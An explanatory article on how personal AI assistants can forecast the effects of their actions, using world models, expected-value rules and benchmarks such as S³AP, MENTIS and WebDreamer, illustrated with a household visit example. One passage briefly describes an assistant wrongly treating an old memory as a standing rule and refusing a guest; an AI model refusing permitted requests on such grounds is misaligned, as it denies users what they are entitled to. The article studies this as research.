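# How a personal AI assistant can predict what its actions will do to the world and to the people involved

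## What the assistant has to predict, and for whom

A personal AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works for a particular person or household and has access to some of their accounts, such as mail, calendar and photos. Current products also use those accounts to send messages, book appointments and ask for refunds. Each of these actions affects the user and often other people. An assistant can choose what to do by forecasting what each possible action would lead to and taking the one it expects to turn out best. This method is much easier to apply to chess than to family life, and it comes from decision theory and research on planning in artificial intelligence.

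### A request from Ana's mother

Suppose a household assistant's *users*, the people it works for, are a couple named Ana and Ben. On Wednesday Ana's mother writes to ask whether she can stay this weekend. She is a *third party*, someone who is affected by the assistant's action but is not its user. The assistant's *candidate actions* are the things it could do, such as accept, decline, propose another weekend or ask Ben first. Doing nothing is also a candidate action, since it would leave Ana's mother waiting while her train fare goes up.

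To compare the candidate actions, the assistant must forecast how each would change the *world state*, meaning everything relevant that is true at a given moment, including records, commitments, relationships and what people believe. Changes to records are easy to predict. If the assistant accepts, the calendar gains an entry and the spare room has an occupant. Ana has also made her mother a promise, even if nobody writes it down. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey preprint that has not been peer reviewed, places software in a "digital world", where a program's rules determine nearly every change. Predictions about software can still be wrong about an error code or a permission check, but anyone can run the program and compare the result with the forecast.

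Other people's responses follow looser rules. Ana's mother may gladly take a different weekend, press for this one, or ring Ana to ask what is wrong. Ben may be pleased, or may say he would have liked to be asked. Chu and colleagues call changes in this "social world" reflexive, because what people believe about a situation alters it. If Ana's mother comes to think she is unwelcome, she may stop asking, and she and Ana may grow distant only because she believed it. They also call such changes normative, because shared conventions about what people should do help determine what happens. If Ana and Ben have an understanding that neither invites a guest without asking the other, accepting on Wednesday breaks it even if Ben would have said yes. Prediction gets harder still when several people respond to one another as well as to the assistant.

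The assistant needs to forecast the users' *social experience* separately. This is what an interaction is like for the people in it, both as they feel it at the time and as they judge it later. If Ben writes "fine" but is very annoyed, the assistant can read his reply but not his annoyance. People may also judge an interaction differently later than they did at the time. For example, a crowded weekend can be tiring on Sunday and a fond memory by the summer.

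Since nobody can observe an experience directly, researchers measure it through proxies. They ask people for ratings straight after an interaction or some days later, look at what people do afterwards, or have outsiders score the exchange. Some replace the outsider with an *LLM judge*, a language model that assigns the scores. Many experiments also replace a person like Ana's mother with a *simulated person*, a language model prompted or trained to respond as a given person or kind of person would. Each proxy yields an *outcome measure*, one named consequence with a number attached, such as cost, goal completion or trust.

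The proxies can conflict. *Design Sketches* (2026), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, outlines a system for recommending things to read and watch. The system would record what a user is naturally drawn to and, separately, which items the same user rates as worthwhile a few days later. It would combine the two so that it does not simply maximise whichever is easiest to collect. Forethought cautions that people giving the delayed ratings may struggle to judge in retrospect what was useful to them. A family visit is quite different from a news feed, but the same problem applies. An assistant that learned only from Ana's and Ben's immediate reactions would learn to avoid awkward questions, so it would not ask Ben first.

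### World models and what they leave out of sight

A *world model* is a model that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. In the notation of Chu and colleagues, the environment moves from one state to the next according to

$$x_{t+1} \sim T(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state. A world model is a learned approximation to $T$. A *social world model* also predicts other people's responses and changes in what they believe, want or feel.

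A *rollout* is a sequence of predictions in which each one starts from the one before. Accepting might lead Ana's mother to buy a ticket, after which Ben might find the visit in the calendar, and he and Ana might then talk on Thursday night. The *horizon* is how far ahead the forecast reaches, in steps or in time. A one-step horizon covers the mother's reply, while a one-week horizon includes the visit. A longer horizon includes more of what Ana and Ben care about, but early errors have more steps in which to grow.

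Chu and colleagues set three conditions that a model must meet before its rollouts can be used to make decisions. A rollout has to stay usable over the whole horizon, change in a stable and sensible direction when the action changes, and respect the rules of its domain, so that a broken promise, for instance, has consequences. The second condition matters most for choosing an action. A model that predicts a pleasant weekend whatever the assistant writes back might be right most of the time, because most weekends with a parent are pleasant, but it would be useless for deciding what to write.

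The assistant also sees only part of the state, which is called *partial observability*. The shared calendar shows an empty weekend, but Ben may have promised a colleague a finished report by Monday, in a work account that the assistant cannot open. Formally, the assistant receives an observation $o_t$ that depends on the hidden state $x_t$, and it keeps a belief $b_t$, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It revises this belief after every action and new observation. If it asks Ben about the weekend and he answers "can we talk tonight?", it should raise the probability of an obstacle.

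The idea of trying out actions on an internal model goes back at least to 1943. According to an article on world models in Mint, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in a book that year that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and test hypotheses on it before acting. Without such a model, a creature could only react, flinching from pain and reaching for food. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards, later turned the idea into a working method. Chu and colleagues cite Richard Sutton's 1991 work on agents that learn how their environment changes and use this to imagine futures before they act. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber combined a network that compresses what the agent observes, a network that predicts what comes next, and a separate controller that picks the action.

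### The rule for comparing actions

A world model gives only the predictions. To choose, the assistant also needs a value for each predicted outcome, and the standard rule from decision theory puts the two together:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid k, a)\, U(s)$$

Here $a$ is a candidate action, $s$ is a possible outcome, and $k$ is all the information the assistant has, such as the message, the calendar and past conversations. $p(s \mid k, a)$ is the probability of the outcome given that information and that action, and $U(s)$ is how good the outcome would be. Under this rule, the assistant lists the possible outcomes of each action, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total.

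The following numbers are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100. They are based on an assumed 30% chance that Ben has to work this weekend.

| Candidate action | Value if Ben is free (70%) | Value if Ben has to work (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 90 | 20 | 69 |
| Decline | 35 | 45 | 38 |
| Propose another weekend | 60 | 65 | 61.5 |
| Ask Ben first, then accept or propose another weekend | 85 | 60 | 77.5 |

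Each value is already an average over possible outcomes. The 60 for proposing another weekend, for example, could come from a 60% chance that Ana's mother happily accepts the new date (worth 80) and a 40% chance that she takes the proposal as a refusal (worth 30). Asking Ben first subtracts five points in either case, for the delay and the interruption, but lets the assistant pick the better reply once it has his answer.

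Asking is the better choice here because the assistant puts the chance that Ben has to work at 30%. If that chance were below one in nine and the values stayed the same, accepting at once would be better. The decision therefore depends on a probability that the shared calendar can't provide, so it matters whether the assistant's probabilities have good *calibration*, meaning that events to which it gives 30% happen about 30% of the time.

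The values are just as open to question. Chu and colleagues exclude rewards and planning from their definition of a world model, which is useful because an assistant can predict the weekend perfectly and still value it wrongly. The 20 in the table combines Ana's pleasure at seeing her mother and Ben's lost working time into one figure, which requires a way of weighing one user against the other. The rule does not provide one, nor does it specify how much the mother's disappointment should count.

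### Answering without a comparison

A language model can also answer Ana's mother directly. It reads her message and any mail and calendar entries the program has retrieved, then generates a reply that fits. "We'd love to have you!" fits very well, because many people would write that to a parent and the weekend looks empty. But this procedure never compares the consequences of sending that reply with those of asking Ben.

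A direct answer may still involve some prediction. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training a large language model amounts to learning a world model, and Mint reports some evidence for this view. Researchers found that a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board, detailed enough for them to change the colour of single pieces. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagrees, and thinks language models can describe the world but lack a grounded understanding of it. Text about Ben also doesn't determine his state of mind the way a list of moves fully determines an Othello board. Even if Sutskever is right, a forecast that stays implicit in the network gives Ana no probability to question, and nobody can check it afterwards against what Ben did.

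Explicit comparison slows the assistant down, since it must generate and score several futures before it starts writing. Speed is already a concern for assistants that only look things up. Google's paper *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) reports that the company separates general questions from personal ones because the personal ones take longer to process.

### What current assistants do, according to their makers

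Google released Personal Intelligence, the subject of that paper, as a beta version in the United States on 14 January 2026. It lets the Gemini app use a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data if the user turns the connection on. By October it could also use Google Calendar and Maps, according to Business Today's *Google Gemini in Android Auto can now use your Gmail and Photos*. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes standing in a tyre shop without knowing his tyre size. Gemini found the specification, suggested all-weather tyres, referring to photos of family road trips, and read his number plate from another picture.

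Venkatachary says that the model searches for particular details and then draws conclusions across the sources. A user's mail and photos can be orders of magnitude larger than the million tokens (word fragments) that the model can take in at once, so the system selects and condenses the relevant pieces, a technique that Google calls "context packing".

The paper describes several kinds of error but gives no rates for them. The model may credit one family member's tastes to another, especially when a household shares an account. It has trouble with family roles and can mistake a mother for a grandmother. It often treats a confirmation email as proof that an event took place, even though the user cancelled, and it may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner who has left. Woodward gives the example of a father with hundreds of photos from a golf course. The model might take him for a golf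 enthusiast, when he goes for his son's sake. These are all mistakes about the present, and a forecast for Ana and Ben that started from them would repeat them. Neither of these two Google documents describes a step that predicts how another person will respond to what the assistant does.

Later products take more actions. In Woodward's *Put Gemini to work for you* (November 2026), Gemini phones two dealerships, finds a free slot in the user's calendar and adds the appointment. OpenAI launched personal agents called dots on 29 September 2026. They can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) gives an example close to Ana's case, in which a dot notices a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event the user is organising and helps rearrange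 the shifts. This affects the volunteers, who are third parties and might mind the change.

Some assistants also serve more than one person. Thomas Kurian, head of Google Cloud, says Google's workplace version of Gemini can work "on behalf of a group of people" (CBS News, *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code*, 2026).

To keep users in control, OpenAI relies at least partly on permission. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has headings for access, permissions and the approval of actions, and *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) quotes the company on built-in rules for when a dot may act alone and when it must ask. A dot can follow such rules without predicting anything, so they are not evidence that it predicts how the volunteers will take the change. In Ana's household, an approval step would help only if the assistant asked the right person. Ana has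 not heard about Ben's report, so she would approve the warm reply at once.

Forethought's note proposes forecasts about other people. One of its sketches, "deep briefing", is a system that would prepare a user for a decision by working out who has a stake in it and why, what might happen ($p$), and how good or bad each result would be ($U$). Writing in January 2026, Forethought expected the models of the time to give sound standard advice in standard situations and to do worse the more a case depended on its details.

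## Recording the situation and what each person knows

A world model predicts the next state from the present one, so the assistant has to describe how things stand on Wednesday before it can forecast anything. If Ben has promised his colleague a report and the description omits the promise, every rollout will start with his weekend wrongly recorded as free, and a more accurate model of what happens next wouldn't correct that error.

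The assistant learns about a situation mostly from text, which leaves much of it out. The message "Can I come and stay this weekend?" doesn't show why Ana's mother wants to come now, how her last visit went, or whether Ben has seen the message. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of language models' difficulty with social situations to similar gaps in the text they learn from. Writers mention striking events and leave out ordinary ones, a pattern linguists call reporting bias. They also seldom spell out what each person thinks. Many stories have a narrator who knows everything, while the people in a real situation each know only part of it.

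What people know is part of the world state, just as the calendar is. The message, the calendar and the spare room may all be the same, but Ana will probably suggest another weekend if she knows about the report, and she will say yes if she doesn't. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) likewise treats "Sam believes the bag contains chocolate" and "Sam believes the bag contains popcorn" as different hypotheses about the world, even if everything else in the two descriptions matches.

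### The S³AP record

Zhou and colleagues propose the Structured Social Simulation Analysis Protocol (S³AP), a format for recording a situation and what each person knows. A language model they call the parser turns a story into a series of time steps, each with a time label and three fields.

The *state* field describes the world, including all the people in it, just before anyone acts. The *observations* field lists what each person can perceive at that step. If someone perceives everything in the state field, the parser writes a short marker instead of repeating it, and if someone notices nothing, it writes "none". The *actions* field lists what each person then does.

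The parser puts a person's beliefs, feelings and goals in that person's observations rather than in a separate field. Markers around them show that nobody else can see them. Zhou and colleagues call these "introspective observations", since people notice their own moods and aims as well as what is in front of them.

Here is Ana's household in this format, assuming that Ben did promise the report.

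| Field | Tuesday, 4 pm | Wednesday, 9 am |
|---|---|---|
| State | Ben is at his office. The shared calendar is empty for the weekend. | Ben owes a colleague a report by Monday. The shared calendar is still empty for the weekend. |
| Observations: Ana | None | Sees the empty calendar. Mental state: believes Ben is free all weekend. |
| Observations: Ben | A colleague asks him for a report by Monday. Mental state: wants to help, expects to lose his Saturday. | None. Mental state: plans to work on Saturday and thinks Ana has nothing arranged. |
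| Observations: Ana's mother | None | None. Mental state: misses Ana, assumes the couple would tell her if the date didn't suit them. |
| Actions | Ben promises the report and adds nothing to the shared calendar. | Ana's mother writes to Ana to ask whether she can stay this weekend. |

Ana's belief is false, which is clear without a label because her entry contradicts the state field beside it. She is mistaken because she observed nothing when Ben made his promise, as the Tuesday column shows. A model that reads the table can predict that Ana will happily accept and that Ben will find out afterwards.

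The assistant couldn't fill in this table, however, because it has no access to Ben's work account. It would be missing the Tuesday column and would have to guess Wednesday's state. S³AP also has no field for a probability, so the assistant could keep two records, one with the promise and one without, and forecast from each. With the earlier numbers, the first would get a weight of 30% and the second 70%.

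### The decision process behind the format

Zhou and colleagues based the fields on a mathematical framework called a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*. "Decentralised" means that several people each choose their own actions and nobody with a complete view directs them all. "Partially observable" means that each of them, like the assistant, sees only part of the situation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and on what everyone does now.

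For one agent $i$, with $-i$ standing for everybody else, a social world model has to supply two predictions:

$$p(A_t^{-i} \mid S_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t^{-i}, a_t^i)$$

The first is the probability of what the others do at this step, given the state $S_t$. The second is the probability of each possible next state once agent $i$ and the others have acted. Agents who act at the same step don't know what the others are doing, so Ana's mother can't react to the assistant's reply in the step when the assistant sends it. She responds one step later, after the reply has appeared among her observations.

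In S³AP, a language model reads the record and writes a prediction without calculating these probabilities. The equations mainly specify what the record must contain.

The Markov condition is hard to meet for a family. If last summer's visit ended in a quarrel that Ben still thinks about, the present state has to include the quarrel. S³AP has no memory field. Earlier time steps stay in the text, but the model may not use them. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, instead divides the state into the environment, everyone's memories and everyone's observations, and adds a separate rule for how memories change. This better suits a household with years of shared history.

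### Does the record help a model answer questions?

Zhou and colleagues tested S³AP on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, all about fictional people. ToMi is based on the Sally-Anne test from psychology, in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the question is where the absent character thinks the object is. ParaToMi rewords the same stories to make the actions harder to follow. HiToM's questions are about what one character thinks another thinks, and some of its characters lie. FANToM uses group conversations that people join and leave, and a model solves a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly. MMToM-QA's questions are about the goals and beliefs of someone searching for things at home.

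OpenAI's model o3 wrote the records without seeing the questions. Seven models then answered the questions using step-by-step reasoning, once with only the story and once with both the story and the record.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy, story only | Average accuracy, story and S³AP record |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 87.3% | 92.5% |
| ParaToMi | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| HiToM | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| FANToM | 38.5% | 49.6% |
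| MMToM-QA | 57.0% | 59.8% |

The record improved scores for 30 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain on HiToM may be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The record can also slightly lower scores that are already near 100%. o3's own score fell from 99.8% to 98.3% on ToMi, though it rose from 54.7% to 64.2% on FANToM.

A cheap model was clearly good enough to keep such records in one test, which matters because an assistant would have to update its record with every message. The model o1 answered 83.5% of the ParaToMi questions correctly from the story alone and 94.3% with records written by the cheaper o3-mini, which scored only 81.7% by itself. Zhou and colleagues conclude that describing a social situation and reasoning about it are partly separate skills. With its own records, o1 scored 93.3%. That is a difference of about six questions out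 of 600, so the evidence that o3-mini keeps better records than o1 is weak.

The gains seem to come from stating the information rather than from the format. When Zhou and colleagues put the same fields into a plain bulleted list for 100 questions, o1 scored 92%, compared with 91% with the original data format and 88% with no record.

They also examined 64 ParaToMi cases that o1 got wrong while using its own records. In 51 of them (79.7%), the parser had misread the situation. Only five were purely reasoning failures, and the other eight had no clear cause. The main difficulty in these stories is tracking who saw what and when. For example, a parser misreads the story if it records that Ana knows about the report merely because the story mentions it. An inbox is harder to parse because it may not mention the report at all, so these scores probably overstate how well an assistant would do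 with real mail.

A record of who knows what should also help an assistant keep confidences, for example by not telling Ana's mother about Ben's troubles at work. On 200 tasks from the privacy benchmark ConfAIde, models had to summarise a meeting without revealing private details to outsiders. Only four of seven models did better with the record. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 57.5% to 74.0%, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 83.5% to 78.5%. Zhou and colleagues also use the records to revise an agent's next action, in a method called Foresee and Act.

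### Tests of newer models

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do well on the simplest questions. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look for an object in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave a probability of close to 100% to the container where the character falsely believed the object to be, while GPT-4o gave it only 43% in one version of the task.

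A better record could still improve results on harder tests. In *Beyond Large Language Models*, Wang and Tong (2026) used DynToM, a set of questions about how fictional characters' beliefs, emotions and intentions change over several scenes. The best of four recent general models, Gemini-3.8-Flash, answered 84.35% of 1,420 questions correctly, and Wang and Tong's own system answered 96.48%.

Their system carries past mental states forward, which S³AP has no mechanism for. Each past event $i$ has an importance $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1 and a distance in time $d_i$, and its weight in the present state is

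$$w_i = \theta_i \exp\left(-\frac{d_i}{3 + 57\,\theta_i}\right).$$

The influence of a trivial event fades on a time scale of three days, and the influence of the most important events on a scale of 60 days. Even the worst quarrel would keep only about 0.2% of its original weight after a year, though many families remember quarrels much more strongly than that. Wang and Tong partly make up for this with a second store for lasting interpretations, such as "her visits always end badly", which grow stronger whenever something similar happens.

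Current tests also tend to treat a belief as something a person either has or lacks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), which introduces another benchmark of this kind, leaves uncertainty, degrees of trust and beliefs drawn from indirect cues to future work. Ana may only half expect Ben to be free, and a good record would have to include that uncertainty.

### Updating the physical and the mental state together

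S³AP's tests ask mostly about the situation as it stands. Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, go on to predict how the situation changes, and divide the state into a physical part and a mental part:

$$s_t = (s_t^{phy}, s_t^{ment})$$

The physical part covers objects, people's positions and surroundings. The mental part has separate entries for each person's beliefs, attention, goals, intentions, emotions, preferences and obligations, and for relationships and the general atmosphere. Fei and Zhao argue that both parts are needed because a model given only the physical part must make the same prediction for any two situations that are physically the same. If people would act differently in those situations because they believe different things, at least one prediction will be wrong.

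They divide actions in the same way. When the assistant sends "We'd love to have you!", the physical part is a message arriving on a phone, and the mental part is a welcome. The two parts of the next state then follow from

$$T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = T^{phy}(s_{t+1}^{phy} \mid s_t^{phy}, s_t^{ment}, a_t^{phy}) \; T^{ment}(s_{t+1}^{ment} \mid s_t^{phy}, s_t^{ment}, a_t^{phy}, a_t^{ment}).$$

The intended meaning $a_t^{ment}$ appears only in the second factor, because an intended welcome changes nothing in the physical world unless someone sends it. The present mental state appears in both factors, because what Ben wants affects what he physically does next and how he feels about it.

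Fei and Zhao built a system called MENTIS that follows this scheme with existing language models and no extra training. It works through a scene in six stages:

1. It writes down the physical and mental state.
2. It works out what the person in question can see, hear and infer, and removes everything else.
3. It splits each possible action into its physical and mental parts.
4. It predicts the physical and mental state that would follow each action.
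5. It scores each predicted future on whether this person would act that way, whether it is physically possible, and whether it fits the social setting.
6. A fixed rule outside the language model picks the action with the highest score.

The test set, Menti-Bench, has 448 fictional scenes, of which 320 are text, 100 are images and 28 are videos with sound. For each scene, a model chooses a character's most likely next action from six options. The most likely action may not be the best one. Fei and Zhao ran eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The scores below are average F1 scores out of 100, and people scored 98.5.

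| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Options only, without the story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.6 |
| Majority vote over six reasoned answers | 77.9 |
| Free-form notes on the state, then an answer | 80.3 |
| Structured physical and mental state, then an answer | 82.6 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without the mental part | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without the physical part | 71.4 |
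| MENTIS with the two parts predicted independently | 81.5 |

Writing down a structured state before answering raises the score by eight points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and simulating the consequences adds another five. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the full system beat direct answering by 26.4 points on scenes about relations between people, but by only 14.0 on scenes about objects and resources. This difference would be expected if the gain comes mainly from recording people's mental states.

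Fei and Zhao argue that extra computation can't explain the gains, because MENTIS beats the vote over six answers. I don't think this result rules out that explanation.

The comparison is uneven because MENTIS makes twelve separate predictions about the next state for each question (one physical and one mental for each of the six options) before it scores anything.

To find the weakest stage, Fei and Zhao replaced MENTIS's output with a correct version from human annotators, one stage at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.7 before any replacement. Correct next states raised the score by 3.5 points, a correct starting state by 2.8, correct observations by 1.7 and correctly described actions by 0.7. With all four, the score was 97.0. They conclude that the main bottleneck is simulating how a situation changes, followed by reading the present situation.

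The order of those two is uncertain because the gap between them is 0.7 points, or roughly three of 448 scenes. The errors also overlap, because a misread starting state leads to wrong next states, and supplying correct next states hides the misreading. Zhou and colleagues found that misreading the situation was the main source of error, but ParaToMi asks what a character believes at the end of a story, so it requires little simulation of future events. In both tests, the story contains the facts the parser needs. Ana's assistant has only messages and a calendar, so errors in its starting state are likely to matter more than they do on Menti-Bench.

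### What the assistant remembers about its users

Much of the starting state comes from conversations weeks or years old, and some of it will no longer be true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats each message as partial and noisy evidence about a user's hidden state. In its example, a user mentions enjoying the daily bike ride to work, then months later reports a broken leg without mentioning the bike. The two messages don't contradict each other, but an assistant planning next week's commute should no longer suggest cycling.

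Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios with the help of a language model, had experts check them, and placed them in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. They gave each system three kinds of request. One asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes the old fact is still true by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The last simply asks for a commute plan. The best of the models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the requests correctly. Systems often found the newer message but failed to act on it.

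Sometimes the assistant doesn't find the newer message at all. Many assistants search their memory for text that resembles the question, and "Where does Ben work?" resembles the entries for his old job and his new one about equally, since both name Ben. *StaleBench* (2026) measured this on facts from the public database Wikidata and found that the search returned the outdated version 53% of the time. The mechanism would be the same for facts about private households, which the test didn't include.

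One change can also make several memories wrong. If Ben's new job has different hours, "Ben is free on Fridays" may be wrong, and so may the plan for a weekly Friday dinner. *PACMI* (2026) tests this with 100 constructed cases in which a new fact affects an old memory, a second memory based on the first, and a decision based on the second. Memories also stay relevant for different lengths of time, so an assistant shouldn't delete everything old. A nut allergy matters for decades, while a cold matters for a week. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) therefore distinguishes transient, contested and stable facts, and allows how long a memory should last to vary between users.

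An accurate, current memory can still mislead an assistant. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that apply a memory outside its proper scope or let it override present facts. If Ben once asked for no guests during a hectic month at work, an assistant could wrongly treat this as a standing rule and refuse a visit from Ana's mother.

Wrong inferences are harder to remove once the assistant has stored them as facts. Google's example of the father who photographs golf courses for his son's sake shows how easily they arise. Except for records of particular episodes, *DyadMem* (2026) allows information into long-term memory only if the user has stated or confirmed it, it concerns the right person, it is likely to change a later answer, and it is hard to look up elsewhere. A single purchase or complaint doesn't prove a lasting preference, and the assistant's own guesses are not stored.

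However, S³AP and MENTIS both depend on guesses about what people believe and want. The assistant can use a guess for the forecast at hand without saving it as a fact about Ben. Fei and Zhao recommend treating every inferred mental state as a hypothesis with its own uncertainty, which the person concerned can see and correct. *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) describes a design in which each revised estimate of a person's state becomes the anchor for later forecasts, so a wrong guess about Ben on Wednesday could still distort a forecast in the spring.

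The assistant's memory also contains only what people have told it or let it read. Most tests of memory don't detect what is missing. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that LongMemEval, a widely used benchmark on which memory systems score between 68% and 85%, tests only recall of facts stated explicitly in the conversation. It doesn't test whether the memory captures how a person reasons. An assistant could score well by recalling the date on which Ben wrote "fine", without having learned that he writes this when he is annoyed.

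## Predicting changes to calendars, accounts and web pages

Once the assistant has a record of the situation, it can start forecasting. A train booking is one of the easier things to forecast, because it stays the same until someone changes it.

Suppose that on Wednesday the assistant accepted the visit, and Ana then bought her mother a ticket for Friday. That evening Ben mentioned his report, and everyone agreed to move the visit to the following weekend. Ana now asks the assistant to move the ticket by a week. The booking page has buttons for changing the ticket, cancelling it and reading the fare conditions. The assistant doesn't know whether the fare is refundable, and it may be unable to undo a wrong click. Nobody else is likely to change the booking in the meantime, so the assistant can predict the result without accounting for several people acting at once.

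### The propose, simulate and score loop

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a web-browsing system called WebDreamer that simulates each click before making it. It would handle Ana's ticket as follows:

1. **Propose.** A language model receives Ana's request, a screenshot with a number on everything clickable, a text list of the same elements, the page's address and the previous action. It suggests several next actions.
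2. **Filter.** The model reads through the suggestions and drops those that are very unlikely to help. Its instructions are to keep indirect steps that could be useful later.
3. **Simulate.** For each remaining action, the model describes what would change on the page, such as a new menu, a missing button or a different price.
4. **Score.** The model compares the predicted changes with Ana's request. It gives 1 if they complete the task, 0.5 if they put it on the right track and 0 otherwise. WebDreamer averages several simulations and scores for each action.
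5. **Act and look again.** The system takes the action with the highest average, looks at the real page that results and starts over.

In symbols, the system chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A'_t} \text{score}(\text{sim}(o_t, a)),$$

where $o_t$ is the page it sees now, $A'_t$ is the filtered list of actions, and sim and score are the third and fourth steps. With invented scores, the first round for Ana's ticket might look like this:

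| Candidate action | Predicted change | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Change booking" | A calendar of other dates opens, and the ticket stays valid. | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Click "Fare conditions" | The fare rules open, and the ticket stays valid. | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.33 |
| Click "Cancel ticket" | The ticket disappears, with a refund in only one of three simulations. | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.17 |

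This roughly follows the expected-value rule, with repeated simulations in place of the probabilities and the three-level score in place of each outcome's value. But the score measures only progress on the request. If Ana didn't mention cost, a free change and one with a £40 fee would both score 1.

The use of one language model as both planner and world model dates from 2023, when *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* applied it to planning and mathematical problems. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 76,369 state changes in text environments and concluded from GPT-4's results that language models could not yet simulate such worlds reliably.

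WebDreamer's results also come from an old model, GPT-4o. WebDreamer completed 37% of 100 tasks on live websites, compared with 26% when GPT-4o chose its actions directly. On 104 tasks from a second set of live sites, it completed 25.0%, compared with 20.2%, a difference of only about five tasks. The comparison is still useful because Gu and colleagues also tested a version in which the model scored actions without simulating their outcomes. That version did only slightly better than choosing actions directly, so most of the benefit came from predicting the outcomes.

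### How much of the next state to predict

A web page can fill thousands of tokens, but a click usually changes only a few elements. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) introduced the World-Model-Augmented (WMA) agent, whose world model learns to describe only the important changes, such as an updated price. The paper's motivating example is an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable item because it can't foresee the result. WMA was 6.8 times cheaper and 5.3 times faster than an agent that searched for a solution by trying out actions.

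*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, recommends predicting the whole next state when it is compact, as a calendar entry is, and only the changes when the page is large. Descriptions of changes work about as well as raw page code for predictions a few steps ahead, but they get worse fastest as the number of steps grows. Some newer systems therefore predict the change and then apply it to the old page to reconstruct the new one. *WebWorld* (2026), which learned from about a million recorded browsing sessions, predicts each page from the instruction and all earlier pages and actions, so it can still use a date that the assistant chose two pages ago.

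SimuRA, by Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025), plans using descriptions in ordinary language. For Ana's booking, a description might mention the Friday ticket and the open change form but leave out the menus and advertisements. LLM360's *SimuRA* (2025), an announcement from the team behind the system, reports improvements of up to 124% in browsing experiments. This is the largest relative improvement, and a rise from 10% to 22.4% of tasks completed, for example, would produce it.

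Many assistants act through *tool calls* instead of clicking through web pages. A tool call is a structured request to a program, such as one to change a given ticket to a given date. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) simulated the responses to such calls. An agent first wrote a complete plan using only simulated responses, then carried it out with real tools. The test had 24 tasks, each requiring tools from two or three services, and an LLM judge assigned most of the scores. The table compares ordinary tool use with the simulating agent that had the highest overall score.

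| Measure (out of 100) | Ordinary tool use | Planning with simulated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an appropriate tool | 41.5 | 59.6 |
| Giving it the right parameters | 31.3 | 61.0 |
| Tool calls that ran successfully | 77.7 | 100.0 |
| Fulfilling the user's request | 46.8 | 32.8 |
| Overall score, without successful calls | 36.1 | 44.8 |

Simulation improved the agents' tool calls but gave users worse results. All six simulating agents fulfilled less of the request than the ordinary one did, though the overall score doesn't show this. They probably did worse because they fixed their plans before seeing any real response. Ganapavarapu and Patel left out plan revision because of the computation it requires. If a simulated timetable omits the only direct train, an assistant could correctly book a worse one. Simulation also used many more tokens. Ordinary tool use took 49,000 per task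 on average, while the simulating agent that used the most took 302,000.

### How accurately a trained model predicts

The value of these methods depends heavily on how realistic the world model is, according to *WebSynthesis* (2025), which was discussing WebDreamer and WMA. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately models predict the next state in five text environments. They trained two small open models on recordings of GPT-4o attempting tasks in four of the environments and on a public set of 160,000 tool calls for the fifth. The table shows how often predictions matched the next state exactly for one of the trained models, Qwen2.5-7B, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received instructions but no training on the task.

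| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (tool calls) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

In TextWorld, exact matching counts a correct prediction as an error if it is worded differently. On a looser measure based on shared words, the trained model scored 79.2 out of 100 for tool calls, which suggests that many of the answers marked wrong were close.

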